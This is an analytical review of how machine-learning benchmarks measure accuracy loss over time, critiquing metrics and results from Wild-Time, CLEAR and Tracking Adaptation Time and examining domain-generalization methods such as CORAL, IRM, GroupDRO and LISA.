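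Lin and colleagues argue that in-domain accuracy overstates how well a model will perform in use. Models are used on data from after their training period, and a random split within a period leaves out the change in between. In the example, accuracy is 86% on the random split but 78% in the next period. The accuracies on the diagonal are correct for the past, but it is a mistake to present them as forecasts. They can also be too low as forecasts. Model 3 scores 72% on held-out examples from its own period and 86% on the next one, because period 4 is easier.

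*CLEAR* proposes a streaming protocol as an alternative to splitting each period's data into training and test sets. A model trains on all the labelled data from one period and is tested on all the data from the next, which then becomes the new training set. Each period has 3,300 labelled images. A 70/30 split leaves 2,310 for training and 990 for testing, while the streaming protocol uses all 3,300 for both. With 3.3 times as many test images, the random error of each accuracy figure falls by almost half.

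This leaves no held-out examples from the past, because the models have trained on all of them. The matrix therefore has no entries on or below the diagonal, and forgetting can't be measured. Lin and colleagues accept this because, they argue, accuracy on outdated data matters less to someone who runs a model on new data. That is reasonable for a classifier of new photographs, but evaluating a search engine for old photographs would require the missing entries.

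Next-domain accuracy isn't comparable between the two protocols because the streaming models have 43% more training data. Learning without Forgetting, a method that trains each new model to preserve the outputs of the old one, had an in-domain accuracy of 77.8% under the random split. Its next-domain accuracy was 75.7% with the same amount of training data and 78.8% with all the training data. Comparing 77.8% with 78.8% would make the model appear to do better on later data than on data from its own period.

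The "next" bucket in *CLEAR* is also fairly close in time to the training data. A bucket covers about 0.8 years on average, and the first photographs in a test bucket can date from the same day as the last ones in the training data. Lin and colleagues note that labelling, training and deployment take time. A real model would therefore probably miss the start of the next bucket, which should be the easiest part for it.

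### Decay and forgetting curves

Holzinger and Colletti reduce the matrix to one number, the decay:

$$\text{Decay} = \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_{i} A_{i,i}}_{\text{diagonal}} - \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_{i<j} A_{i,j}}_{\text{future cells}}.$$

For measures where lower is better, such as the squared error of a predicted star rating, they swap the two terms so that a positive decay always means worse performance. In the example the decay is 86 − 72 = 14 points, the same as *CLEAR*'s in-domain accuracy minus its forward transfer. For the diagonal and earlier cells, Holzinger and Colletti test on a held-out 30% of each period. For future cells, they test on the entire period, since the model has seen none of it.

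This number mixes the age of a model with the amount of data it was trained on. Three of the six future cells come from model 1, two from model 2 and one from model 3. Under cumulative training, the models with the most future cells have the least training data. In a long matrix, the first half of the cut-offs supplies about three quarters of the future cells. The yearbook matrix has 104 rows and starts in 1905, when there were very few portraits. All 21 networks with a 1905 cut-off scored 40, 50, 60 or 70% on that year, so its held-out set probably had only a handful of pictures. Their predictions for the following century are guesses, and all the errors count as decay.

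Computing the decay separately for each row avoids some of this. The decay is 21.3 points for model 1, 20 for model 2 and −14 for model 3. Holzinger and Colletti report such figures for a few cut-offs. Negative values, which a single decay score hides, are common on real data too. In their results, 18 of the 21 yearbook networks with a 1978 cut-off did better on later years than on 1978.

They also draw forgetting curves, which average all the cells that are the same number of periods ahead:

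$$F(\ell) = \operatorname{mean}_i A_{i,i+\ell}.$$

In the example, $F(0)$ is 86%, $F(1)$ is 78%, $F(2)$ is (60 + 74) / 2 = 67% and $F(3)$ is 64%. $F(1)$ is the same as *CLEAR*'s next-domain accuracy. The name is unfortunate, because in continual learning "forgetting" means losing accuracy on past data, while these curves show accuracy on future data. The curve shows the speed of the decline better than a single average does. Holzinger and Colletti say that it also separates the effect of distance in time from the difficulty of any one period, but it does so only partly, because fewer models contribute to the average as the distance grows. $F(3)$ is only model 1's accuracy on period 4, so the far end of every curve describes the earliest and least trained models.

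To compare networks, Holzinger and Colletti subtract the average of all the networks from each cell. If the networks averaged 70% where model 2 scored 66%, model 2's cell would become −4. This removes the effect of a period being hard for every network. It helps in ranking networks, but it can't show how much accuracy they lose over time, because the average includes that loss too.

### Correcting for harder periods

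Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, try to remove the difficulty of each period by comparing an old model with one trained on the test period itself. Their temporal transfer ratio is

$$g(t,\tau) = \frac{A_{t,\tau}}{A_{\tau,\tau}},$$

and they set any value above 1 to 1. Model 2 falls from 90% on period 2 to 66% on period 3, a loss of 24 points. Model 3, the reference for that period, scores only 72%. So 18 of the 24 points come from the difficulty of period 3, and only 6 from the age of model 2. The ratio is 66/72 = 0.92. The full set is:

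| | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Model 2 | | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Model 3 | | | 0.93 |

Three measures build on this idea. The Stability Horizon is the number of periods for which a model keeps at least a share $\delta$ of the reference accuracy:

$$SH_\delta(t) = \max\{h \ge 0 : g(t,t+h) \ge \delta\}.$$

With $\delta = 0.9$, it is one period for models 1, 2 and 3, although the data for model 3 end there. With $\delta = 0.8$, it is two periods for models 1 and 2.

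The Drift Horizon is the time until accuracy has clearly moved away from its starting point. It adds up the changes that exceed a small tolerance $\epsilon$, and stops when the sum passes a threshold $\lambda$:

$$S_0 = 0, \qquad S_h = \max\big(0,\; S_{h-1} + |A_{t,t+h} - A_{t,t}| - \epsilon\big), \qquad DH_t = \min\{h : S_h > \lambda\}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.02$, $\lambda = 0.10$ and accuracies written as fractions, Model 1 loses 0.08 in the first step, for a sum of 0.06. After the second step, its accuracy is 0.30 below its starting value, which brings the sum to 0.34, above $\lambda$, so its Drift Horizon is 2. Model 2's accuracy is 0.24 below its starting value after one step, so its Drift Horizon is 1.

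The Temporal Adaptation Score is a model's average accuracy over the next $n$ periods, divided by the average accuracy of the reference models on the same periods:

$$TAS_t = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} A_{t,t+k}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} A_{t+k,t+k}}.$$

With $n = 2$, model 1 scores (82 + 60) / (90 + 72) = 0.88 and model 2 scores (66 + 74) / (72 + 92) = 0.85. Iovine and colleagues describe the score as an average of transfer ratios, but the formula is a ratio of averages. Averaging the ratios would give slightly different values, 0.87 for model 1 and 0.86 for model 2.

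Separating age from difficulty is a good idea, but it depends on a strong reference model. Iovine and colleagues define the reference as the best achievable performance for a period, yet they train their ERM reference on one year of data. The satellite set has 21,404 training images from 2012 and 3,465 from 2013, so the 2012 model could easily outperform the 2013 reference on 2013 images. Their single-year ERM models averaged 31.9% accuracy on the years they were trained on, while Yao and colleagues' model, trained on 2002 to 2012 together, reached 54.1% on later years. The two averages cover different years, but a reference that scores 22 points below a model trained on older data is a weak upper bound.

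A weak reference inflates the scores of older models. Suppose period 3 had few examples and model 3 scored 64% on it instead of 72%. Model 2's ratio would rise from 0.92 to 1.03, which is clipped to 1, and its Temporal Adaptation Score would rise from 0.85 to 0.90, even though its predictions are the same. Clipping also hides ratios above 1, which are the clearest evidence that the reference is too weak.

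Each method is also compared with its own reference, so a method can improve its score by doing worse on the diagonal. One shared reference for all methods, such as the best model that anyone can train for each period, would fix this. Ratios also have a narrower useful range than they seem to on tasks with two classes. Random guessing gets half the portraits right, which would be a ratio of 0.53 against a reference of 95%, so only about the upper half of the scale is useful.

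The Drift Horizon doesn't use the reference. Its formula takes the absolute value of the change, so improvement counts as drift. Model 3 improves from 72% to 86%, its sum reaches 0.12, and it gets a Drift Horizon of 1, the same as model 2, which lost 24 points. Most of model 2's loss came from the difficulty of period 3, which the new measures were meant to remove. Because the changes are in absolute points, a poor model also has little room to drift. On the satellite images, A-GEM, a continual-learning method, fell from 16.2% to 6.9% and still had a Drift Horizon of 6.3 years, about the same as plain fine-tuning, which fell from 32.5% to 27.1%.

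The 6.3-year figure also depends heavily on how Iovine and colleagues treat models that never cross the threshold. They tested at most six years ahead and entered a 7 for every such model. For fine-tuning, eight of the ten values are 7s, so the average of 6.4 years mainly reflects the length of the test. The 7s alone would make the averages similar across methods, though Iovine and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that adaptation has a common limit of about six years.

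The Stability Horizon has a smaller flaw. Iovine and colleagues describe it as the time before a model first drops below the threshold, but the formula gives the last period in which the model is above the threshold. If model 1 had scored 84% on period 4, its ratio there would be 0.91, and its Stability Horizon at $\delta = 0.9$ would be three periods, even though its ratio had already fallen to 0.83 in period 3.

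Both horizons depend on thresholds that Iovine and colleagues set by hand. For the satellite images, they chose $\delta = 0.6$ and $\lambda = 0.15$ to balance sensitivity and robustness, and they give no value for $\epsilon$. They call a crossing of $\lambda$ statistically significant, but they don't derive the threshold from a statistical test or give an error rate for it. A $\delta$ of 0.6 is also very lenient. In the invented matrix, a model could fall to 56% on period 4, where an up-to-date model gets 92%, and still count as stable.

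## How much accuracy is lost on later years, and is time the cause?

ERM lost accuracy on the later years in all six *Wild-Time* tasks, but the loss ranged from 4 points to more than 18. The table gives Yao and colleagues' scores for the fixed split, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds, with standard deviations in brackets. The relative drop is the loss divided by the ID score.

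| Task | ID | OOD | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 97.99 (1.40) | 79.50 (6.23) | 18.5 | 18.9% |
| FMoW-Time | 58.07 (0.15) | 54.07 (0.25) | 4.0 | 6.9% |
| MIMIC-Readmission | 73.00 (2.94) | 61.33 (3.45) | 11.7 | 16.0% |
| MIMIC-Mortality (AUC) | 90.89 (0.59) | 72.89 (8.96) | 18.0 | 19.8% |
| HuffPost | 79.40 (0.05) | 70.42 (1.15) | 9.0 | 11.3% |
| arXiv | 53.78 (0.16) | 45.94 (0.97) | 7.8 | 14.6% |
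| Average | | | 11.5 | 14.6% |

The average is well below the 20% claimed in the paper's abstract. Using each task's worst test period instead of the average over periods gives 17.7 points, or 22.3%, which doesn't match the claim either. The claim may be left over from the workshop version, for which Yao and colleagues reported 21%. That version included the drug data, which had by far the largest loss. Adding that dataset to the six tasks, with its mixed-split score in place of an ID score, brings the average relative drop to 19.7%.

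A drop in accuracy points also means different things on different tasks. On the portraits, the classifier's errors rose from 2 in 100 to about 20 in 100, a tenfold increase. On the satellite images, they rose from 42 in 100 to 46, which a user might not notice.

In all six tasks, the three runs differed more from each other on the later data than on the training years. The yearbook runs had a standard deviation of 1.4 points on the training years and 6.2 on the later ones. A plausible reason is that the training portraits show a network how to classify students of 1965 but not students with the hairstyles of 1975, so its random starting point matters more on the later portraits. With only three runs, the standard error of the score on later years is about 3.6 points for yearbook and 5.2 for mortality. Both losses are clearly real, but their size is uncertain by several points. The small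 loss on satellite images is measured much more precisely.

### The shape of the decline

Yao and colleagues report that accuracy declines gradually on the satellite images and the hospital records, and that models for headlines and paper titles do best on the earliest test year. The average and worst-period scores give more detail.

On the satellite images, 60% of the total loss comes from a single year, probably 2017. ERM averaged 54.1% over the five test years and 46.0% in that worst year, so the other four must average 56.1%, only two points below the ID score.

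The headlines show the opposite pattern, with much of the loss right after the cut-off. ERM averaged 70.4% over the three test years and scored 68.7% in the worst, so it scored at most 73.8% in its best year, 2016. Accuracy was therefore at least 5.6 points below the ID score in the first year after training, and it fell by at most 5.1 points more in the next two. For the paper titles, the average and the worst year are also less than two points apart. If accuracy fell in a straight line over the six test years, it would start at 47.8%, already six points below the ID score, and end at 44.1%.

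This early step may not reflect a sudden change in the world, because the ID score averages over all the training years (2007 to 2016 for the titles). If the later training years were harder than the earlier ones, accuracy would already have been below that average before the cut-off. Comparing the first test year with the last training year would show the size of the step, but the published averages don't allow this.

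Accuracy on the portraits reached a low in the 1980s and partly recovered in the 1990s, so distance in time can't be the only thing that determines it. The 1990s portraits may have been easier because some students' hairstyles were again closer to those of the training years, but nobody has tested this explanation on the benchmark.

*CLEAR* has the smoothest decline. Lin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the first labelled time bucket of Flickr photographs, using image features from a network pretrained on earlier unlabelled photographs. Its accuracy fell from 90% on that bucket to 82% on the tenth, slightly under one point per bucket over about seven years. They also tested nine training procedures, each with a network trained from scratch and with the pretrained features. In all 18 cases, accuracy was lower on the next bucket than on the current one, by 1.7 to 2.8 points for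 the networks trained from scratch and by 0.5 to 1.2 points with the pretrained features.

The later photographs don't seem to be inherently harder to classify. With the training procedure behind the fall from 90% to 82%, the ten models averaged 91.6% on their own buckets. The first model scored about 90%, so the nine later ones averaged about 91.8%. The later models also benefited from earlier training, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that an up-to-date classifier could handle the tenth bucket as well as the first. *CLEAR* also has equal numbers of images per class, which makes it the clearest evidence in these benchmarks that a change in what things look like lowers accuracy.

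### The choice of cut-off

Saying that time causes a loss in accuracy means that a model trained on equally good data from the test years would not have had that loss. The drop from ID to OOD accuracy doesn't establish this by itself, because the later examples may be harder for any model, the method of recording them may have changed, or the cut-off may be an unusually bad one.

*Wild-Time*'s cut-offs produce unusually large gaps by design, because Yao and colleagues tried a range of splits and kept the one with the largest gap. If their limits of 40% and 80% refer to the share of periods, there were 34 possible cut-offs for the portraits, six each for the satellite images and paper titles, three for the headlines and two for the hospital records. The selection is therefore much stronger for some tasks than for others.

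The largest of many gaps may also be partly due to chance. Yearbook runs with different seeds vary by about six points on the later years, so a few of the 34 cut-offs will have large gaps by chance. New runs at the chosen cut-off would remove this part of the exaggeration, but not the part that comes from choosing a truly bad year. Either way, the 18.5-point loss shows how badly an old portrait classifier can do and is weak evidence of the loss after a typical year.

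*Tracking Adaptation Time* gives a better idea of the typical loss. Iovine and colleagues reran the experiments with *Wild-Time*'s software, training a separate ERM model on each year of portraits and testing it on later years. The models averaged 94.7% accuracy on the year they were trained on and 91.8% on later years, a loss of only 2.9 points.

The average loss is 2.9 points rather than 18.5 partly because the two experiments differ. The fixed split tests a model on portraits up to 43 years newer than its training data, while the software's streaming evaluation covers only the next ten years. The re-analysis also averages over many starting years, including years when little changed. A model trained on one year also starts with lower accuracy, so it has slightly less to lose. The 2.9-point figure is more useful to someone who plans to replace a model every few years, but it is an average,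 and ERM's accuracy from the worst starting year was only 70.3%.

In the fixed split, the satellite images have the smallest loss of the six tasks and the portraits have the largest. The order of the two reverses in the re-analysis, where single-year ERM models kept an average of 96.8% of the accuracy of models trained on the test years themselves for the portraits, but only 74.6% for the satellite images. Much of the satellite loss probably comes from the size of the training sets, not their age. The satellite model trained on 2004 data had 1,545 images, while the 2010 model, one of those it was compared with, had 16,498. Neither result is therefore enough to tell which dataset changes more.

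### Were the 1970s harder?

*Tracking Adaptation Time* argues that much of the apparent loss occurs because the later data is harder. Its main example is a pipeline that combines image features learned without labels, using momentum contrast, with models made for data streams. With a training year around 1970, the pipeline was about 99% accurate on portraits from that year and about 77% on later ones. But its accuracy on the later portraits was still about 90% of that of a pipeline retrained on the later years.

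These figures imply that the retrained pipeline averaged about 86% (77 divided by 0.9). By this calculation, 13 of the 22 points come from the later portraits being harder, and the other nine from old training data. Iovine and colleagues also map the portraits' features in two dimensions. The male and female groups are well separated between 1955 and 1964 and increasingly overlap in later decades. The researchers suggest that previously uncommon looks had become more frequent.

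The explanation works less well for ERM. From one starting year, ERM kept only 73.1% of the retrained models' accuracy. Its accuracy on later portraits was at least 70.3% from every starting year, so the retrained models must have averaged at least 70.3 / 0.731, or about 96%. The later portraits were therefore easy for an ERM model trained on data from their year, and the old model did badly because its training data was out of date.

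It seems likely that this happened around 1970 too, although the averages don't establish it. If it did, the portraits of the 1970s were hard for the pipeline but not for ERM, and their "intrinsic difficulty" would depend on the pipeline's features as much as on the data. The overlap in the map is ambiguous in the same way, because the map shows how one network represents the portraits, and another network might separate them well.

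### Training on the test years

Yao and colleagues use the mixed split to check whether the later data is harder. The last column shows how much of the drop from ID to OOD accuracy disappears when ERM trains on all years.

| Task | Trained on earlier years | Trained on all years | ID score | Share of drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 79.50 | 94.57 | 97.99 | 82% |
| FMoW-Time | 54.07 | 57.80 | 58.07 | 93% |
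| MIMIC-Readmission | 61.33 | 57.18 | 73.00 | none |
| MIMIC-Mortality (AUC) | 72.89 | 91.00 | 90.89 | 101% |
| HuffPost | 70.42 | 78.11 | 79.40 | 86% |
| arXiv | 45.94 | 52.12 | 53.78 | 79% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of the later examples doesn't cause the drops. They say that the gap between the two splits is large on all tasks, although their results for readmission go in the other direction. Their yearbook comparison also mistakenly uses the fine-tuning score for the earlier years, 81.98%, instead of the ERM score. The table above uses the ERM score from the main results, which widens the gap from 12.6 to 15.1 points and doesn't change the conclusion.

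A more serious problem is that the training and test examples probably overlap. The description suggests that the mixed split merges the training parts of all periods. If so, about 90% of the later test examples (80% for the hospital records) were also in the training data, and a network could have memorised them.

The effect of memorisation depends on how often the model saw each example. The model for paper titles trains on 384,000 titles, and the merged training set has about 1.85 million. If the mixed split used the same number of updates, the model saw only about one title in five, and hardly any of them more than once. For memorisation to explain the whole gain of 6.2 points, the model would have to be more than 30 points more accurate on the titles it had seen than on the others. Seeing a title once is very unlikely to have such a large effect. The model also trained on the same number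 of titles in both splits, so it didn't gain from more training. The mixed split is therefore good evidence that the dates of the training titles matter.

The case that memorisation raised the score is weaker for the headlines. With the same number of updates as before, the model went through the merged training set more than three times, which is enough for a pretrained language model to memorise many headlines. But it scored 78.1%, below the 79.4% on unseen headlines from the earlier years. If memorisation had raised the score by a lot, it would probably be higher, unless the later headlines are also considerably harder. The results for portraits and satellite images are similar. The models saw each training portrait about three times and each training satellite image fewer than two times, and neither exceeded its ID score.

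The existing data is enough for a fair test. The benchmark sets aside 10% of the examples in each later year, such as 1,172 headlines from 2016. Researchers could train one model on the earlier years and another on the training parts of all years, then test both on these held-out examples. They could give both models the same number of training examples so that only the dates differ.

Even taken at face value, the mixed split does not explain all of the lost accuracy. ERM trained on all years of portraits still averaged 78.6% in its worst year, 16 points below its average over the later years. Unless that year has very few portraits, the gap is too large to be chance. On the satellite images, the mixed split raises worst-year accuracy from 46% to 52%, still six points below the ID score. Some years therefore seem to be harder even for a model that has trained on them, and the average does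 not show this.

### Readmission and the change of medical codes

Readmission is the only task on which training on the later years made the model worse, but neither score is good enough for the comparison to mean much. Yao and colleagues also trained every method on a smaller part of the data. In that experiment, LISA and mixup, two related methods that train on blends of existing examples, both scored exactly 30.29% in the worst test block, with no variation across seeds. This happens when a model gives the same answer for every patient, and the opposite answer would have scored 69.71%.

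ERM, with the full training data, averaged between 59.5% and 63.2% in that block, and the mixed-split model did worse. Both did worse than a rule that always gives the more common answer, so the four-point difference between them is very weak evidence about the effect of time.

The identical answers may also explain why accuracy fell. American hospitals switched from ICD-9 codes to ICD-10 in October 2015. The model's training data ends in 2013, and its test data covers 2014 to 2019. Yao and colleagues' software builds the inputs from the hospital's tables of diagnosis and procedure codes, and the paper describes these inputs as ICD-9 codes throughout. The software either includes the new codes, which weren't in the training data, or drops them, which leaves later patients with empty records. Either way, the model can't distinguish most patients from 2017 to 2019.

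A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that admissions are spread evenly over 2014 to 2016, so that 21 of the 36 months use the old codes and 15 use the new ones, and that each method is right for 30.29% of the patients with new codes, as in the worst block. The two methods were right for 50.7% and 52.9% of all patients in the better block, so they must have been right for about 65% and 69% of those with old codes. That is only two or three points below their ID scores of 67.5% and 71.8%. Admissions may not have been evenly spread, and the worst block might not be 2017 to 2019, but the numbers fit the change of codes very well.

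The mortality task shows the same signs. ERM's AUC was 65.8% in the worse of the two test blocks, which implies about 80% in the better one. Several continual-learning methods, last trained on 2011 to 2013, fell to between 50% and 53% in the worse block, barely better than random guessing. New treatments and a different mix of patients might make a mortality model less accurate, but it is hard to see how a few years of such changes could make diagnoses useless for predicting death. When ERM trained on all blocks, its AUC rose to 91%, as high as on the training years, as we would expect if the later records contain the same information in an unfamiliar code.

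The large differences between runs fit this explanation too. ERM's mortality score varied by 9 points across seeds on the later blocks, compared with 0.6 on the earlier ones. A network represents each code as a list of numbers that starts out random and changes only when the code appears in training. A code that never appears keeps its random numbers, which still affect the prediction.

A change of coding system is a single administrative event with a known date, which a hospital could handle by translating the new codes into the old ones. It would still harm a hospital with an old model as much as any other change over time, but it is weak evidence of how quickly medicine changes. Comparing 2008–2010 with 2011–2013 would give better evidence, because both blocks are from before the switch. Without the two hospital tasks, the average drop on *Wild-Time* is 9.8 points, or 12.9%.

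### Dates and label frequencies

The benchmark dates paper titles by their last update, which creates a different recording problem. The preprint server received about 64,000 new papers in 2009, according to its submission statistics, but the benchmark has 229,161 titles for that year, so at least seven in ten must belong to older papers. The server probably changed many old records at once, since authors are unlikely to have revised so many papers in a single year. The benchmark's totals of 146,167 titles for 2007 and 215,533 for 2015 are also far above the number of new papers in those years.

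These three peaks are all in the training years, so most of the misdated papers, such as an old one dated 2009, still belong in the training set. Among the test years, 2017 has 123,361 titles, close to the roughly 124,000 new papers that year. But 2021 has 223,602 titles and only about 182,000 new papers, so at least 40,000 of its titles are older. If these older titles resemble the training titles, they make the test easier, so misdating can't have caused the measured loss of 7.8 points.

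Changes in label frequencies could account for part of the loss on several tasks. Let $a_y$ be a model's accuracy on examples with label $y$. Its overall accuracy is the average of these, weighted by how common each label is:

$$A = \sum_y P(y)\, a_y.$$

If the examples within each label stay the same, so do the $a_y$, and only the weights $P(y)$ change. The accuracy then changes by

$$\Delta A = \sum_y \big(P_{\text{later}}(y) - P_{\text{earlier}}(y)\big)\, a_y.$$

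For the portraits, this effect is tiny. When Yao and colleagues reduced the training data, one continual-learning method apparently gave the same answer for every portrait. That answer was right for 45.5% of portraits from the training years and 48.8% from the later years, so the share of one sex changed by about 3.3 percentage points. ERM was wrong on 2% of the portraits from the training years. Even if all these errors were on one sex, its accuracy on boys and girls would differ by about 4.4 points. The change in their shares would then alter its overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points, so nearly all of the 18.5-point loss must have another cause.

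With 172 categories of papers, label frequencies can matter much more. Suppose a classifier is right on 70% of titles in some fields and 35% in others. If 20% of all papers moved from the easy fields to the hard ones, accuracy would fall by 7 points, nearly as much as the actual loss, even if people in each field kept writing titles the same way. Yao and colleagues don't report accuracy by category, but recalculating the later accuracy with the category shares of the training years would show how much of the loss the change in shares explains.

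Time still causes this kind of loss, because the fields really did grow or shrink, but it may need a different remedy. If only the frequencies change, adjusting the model for how common each category is could help, and the model wouldn't need to learn anything new about the titles.

### Other evidence from text

Luu and colleagues (2022), in *Time Waits for No One!*, studied eight tasks on other text datasets, drawn from social media, scientific papers, news and reviews. They also found that the loss from using old training data varies greatly between tasks. Yao and colleagues cite work by Lazaridou and colleagues in which language models were worse at predicting text written after their training period, and got worse the later the text was written.

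Agarwal and Nenkova (2022), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, separate two questions that the drop from ID to OOD accuracy combines: whether an existing model gets worse over the years, and whether a model trained on newer data would do better. They found that deterioration depends on the task and is sometimes no concern, while newer training data helped on all the tasks they studied. A model with stable accuracy can therefore still be out of date. For example, later texts that are easier can hide the loss from old training data, and harder ones can exaggerate it.

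When Koh and colleagues tried Amazon and Yelp reviews for *WILDS*, newer training data helped only a little. The words people use to praise or criticise a product probably change more slowly than the names and events in headlines.

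## Do methods built for shifts between places or groups help against change over time?

Methods built for shifts between domains or groups rarely helped in *Wild-Time*. Yao and colleagues compared five of them with ERM on later data from six tasks, and ERM did better in 21 of the 30 comparisons. Most of the nine gains over ERM were no larger than the differences between training runs, while several of the losses were large.

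The same methods also have trouble with natural shifts between places. Yao and colleagues point out that the methods beat ERM in artificial tests such as ColoredMNIST, where the colour of handwritten digits gives a misleading clue to the label, but not on the natural shifts in *WILDS*. The results on later years may therefore reflect a general weakness of the methods rather than anything specific to time.

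### The five methods

Three of the methods, CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO, need training data divided into domains. Let $D$ be the number of domains, and let $R_d(\theta)$ be the average loss on domain $d$ of a model with parameters $\theta$.

CORAL (correlation alignment) compares the features that a network computes just before its final classification step. For each domain, it takes the mean of the features, $\mu_d$, and their covariance matrix, $C_d$, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. It then adds a penalty for differences between domains. Leaving out constant factors, it minimises

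$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d} R_d(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{a<b} \Big( \lVert\mu_a-\mu_b\rVert^2 + \lVert C_a-C_b\rVert^2 \Big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the features look the same in every hospital, a classifier that uses them has a better chance of working in a new one.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features $\phi$ for which one classifier $w$ is the best possible in every domain at once:

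$$\min_{\phi,\,w} \sum_d R_d(w\circ\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_d(w'\circ\phi) \ \text{ for every } d.$$

Suppose short hair means "boy" 99% of the time in one domain and 70% of the time in another. The best classifier for the first domain relies on hair more than the best classifier for the second. No single classifier is optimal in both, so the constraint favours features that leave hair out. This problem is hard to solve directly because it contains a second minimisation for each domain. Yao and colleagues used the standard approximation, IRMv1, which multiplies the model's outputs by a number $s$ and penalises any domain in which changing $s$ from 1 would lower the loss:

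$$\min_\theta \sum_d \Big( R_d(\theta) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_s R_d(s \cdot f_\theta)\big|_{s=1} \big\rVert^2 \Big).$$

Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO) minimises the loss in the worst domain, $\min_\theta \max_d R_d(\theta)$. In practice, it gives more weight during training to domains with high loss. Under this objective, a model with an error rate of 8% in each of two domains is better than one with 4% in one and 10% in the other, although its average error is higher.

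Mixup and LISA blend training examples instead. Mixup takes two examples and a random number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and trains the model on

$$\tilde{x} = \alpha x_i + (1-\alpha)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \alpha y_i + (1-\alpha)y_j.$$

LISA selects which pairs of examples to blend. In the version Yao and colleagues used, both examples have the same label, so the blend keeps it. A blend of two photos, one of a girl from 1935 and one of a girl from 1965, is still labeled as a girl, which should teach the network to ignore the differences in style between them. LISA blends features instead for text and hospital records, where averaging the raw inputs makes no sense.

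LISA can also require the two examples to come from different domains, but Yao and colleagues left out this requirement because earlier work had found that LISA does well without it. So neither mixup nor LISA uses the dates in *Wild-Time*, and if they beat ERM, that is little evidence about whether treating time periods as domains helps.

### Time periods as domains

Yao and colleagues applied the other three methods by treating windows of consecutive periods as domains. A window of length $L$ moves along the $T$ training periods one period at a time, which gives $T-L+1$ overlapping domains. With $T=7$ and $L=3$, there are five domains, covering periods 1–3, 2–4, 3–5, 4–6 and 5–7, although the paper gives four in its illustration of this case. The adapted methods are called CORAL-T, IRM-T and GroupDRO-T.

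The settings in the appendix fit this formula only for the headlines. Five-year windows over the portraits from 1930 to 1970 should give 37 domains, but the appendix lists ten. For the hospital records, it lists three or four domains of three periods each, which is impossible because the training data has only two periods. The software may use a sample of the windows, or shorter ones, but the paper doesn't explain the difference, so it is unclear what the domains were in the hospital tasks.

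### Results on later data

The table gives average scores on the later periods in the fixed split, with standard deviations over three runs in brackets. It also includes SWA, SimCLR and SwAV, three methods that don't use domains. Yao and colleagues tested SimCLR and SwAV only on images.

| Method | Yearbook | FMoW-Time | Readmission | Mortality (AUC) | HuffPost | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
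| ERM | 79.5 (6.2) | 54.1 (0.3) | 61.3 (3.5) | 72.9 (9.0) | 70.4 (1.2) | 45.9 (1.0) |
| CORAL-T | 77.5 (2.2) | 49.4 (0.4) | 57.3 (4.5) | 78.0 (2.6) | 70.1 (0.6) | 42.3 (0.6) |
| IRM-T | 80.5 (3.5) | 45.0 (1.2) | 56.5 (3.4) | 76.2 (6.3) | 70.2 (1.1) | 35.8 (0.9) |
| GroupDRO-T | 77.1 (1.7) | 43.9 (0.6) | 56.1 (4.4) | 76.9 (4.7) | 69.5 (0.5) | 39.1 (0.5) |
| mixup | 76.7 (1.4) | 53.7 (0.5) | 58.8 (4.0) | 73.7 (7.8) | 71.2 (1.2) | 45.1 (0.7) |
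| LISA | 83.7 (4.6) | 52.3 (0.4) | 56.9 (1.0) | 76.3 (8.9) | 70.0 (0.6) | 47.8 (0.5) |
| SWA | 84.3 (3.1) | 54.1 (0.2) | 59.9 (5.5) | 69.5 (1.6) | 71.0 (0.1) | 44.4 (0.8) |
| SimCLR | 78.6 (2.7) | 44.8 (0.2) | | | | |
| SwAV | 78.4 (1.9) | 44.9 (0.8) | | | | |

The largest gain for any of the five methods was CORAL-T's 5.1 points on mortality. With three runs per method, the standard error of this difference is about 5.4 points, so the gain could easily be chance. LISA's gain of 4.2 points on the portraits, with a standard error of 4.5, could also easily be chance. GroupDRO-T's losses were many times their standard errors. It lost 10.2 points on the satellite images (standard error about 0.4) and 6.9 on the paper titles (about 0.6).

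All five methods beat ERM on mortality, but the hospital's change of medical codes probably caused most of the performance loss on this task. CORAL-T's gain comes entirely from the better of the two test blocks. Its AUC in the worse block was 64.8%, a point below ERM's, which implies about 91% in the better block. That is higher than its 88.8% on held-out patients from the training years, so one of the published figures may be wrong.

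LISA's gain of 1.9 points on the paper titles is the only one that clearly exceeds the noise, at about three standard errors. LISA also gained 1.5 points with BERT and 0.8 points with ALBERT, two other pretrained language models that Yao and colleagues tried in place of DistilBERT. On the satellite images, LISA did slightly better than ERM with one network and worse with two. Yao and colleagues didn't try CORAL-T, IRM-T or GroupDRO-T with other networks.

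### Why the losses were so large

On the satellite images, GroupDRO-T and IRM-T had about 47% accuracy on the training years, compared with 58% for ERM. Their accuracy fell by only 2.7 and 1.6 points on the later years, while ERM's fell by 4. They were still less accurate than ERM on the later years, so looking only at the size of the drop would overstate their robustness.

The way these methods sample the training data probably explains part of this. ERM draws examples from the whole training set, so about 74% of its satellite images come from 2010 to 2012. The windowed methods draw equally from each window, however many images it contains. If they use all nine three-year windows from 2002 to 2012, only about 28% of the images they draw come from those last three years. Over 3,000 updates, they would see each image from before 2010 about seven times and each later image less than once on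 average. They would therefore learn from older and less varied data than ERM does.

The sampling probably doesn't account for all of the 9 or 10 points that IRM-T and GroupDRO-T lost, because CORAL-T uses the same sampling and lost only 4.6 points. Mixup and LISA, which don't use windows, lost 0.4 and 1.7 points.

The pattern is similar for the paper titles, where CORAL-T was almost as accurate as ERM on the training years, 53.3% against 53.8%, but 3.6 points worse on the later ones. If CORAL-T draws equally from all seven four-year windows, the share of training titles from 2015 and 2016 falls from 31% to 17%. Recent titles matter on this task, since plain year-by-year fine-tuning, which favours the latest data, beat ERM by more than four points. Training ERM with the same sampling would separate the effect of the sampling from that of the penalties, but Yao and colleagues report no such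 test.

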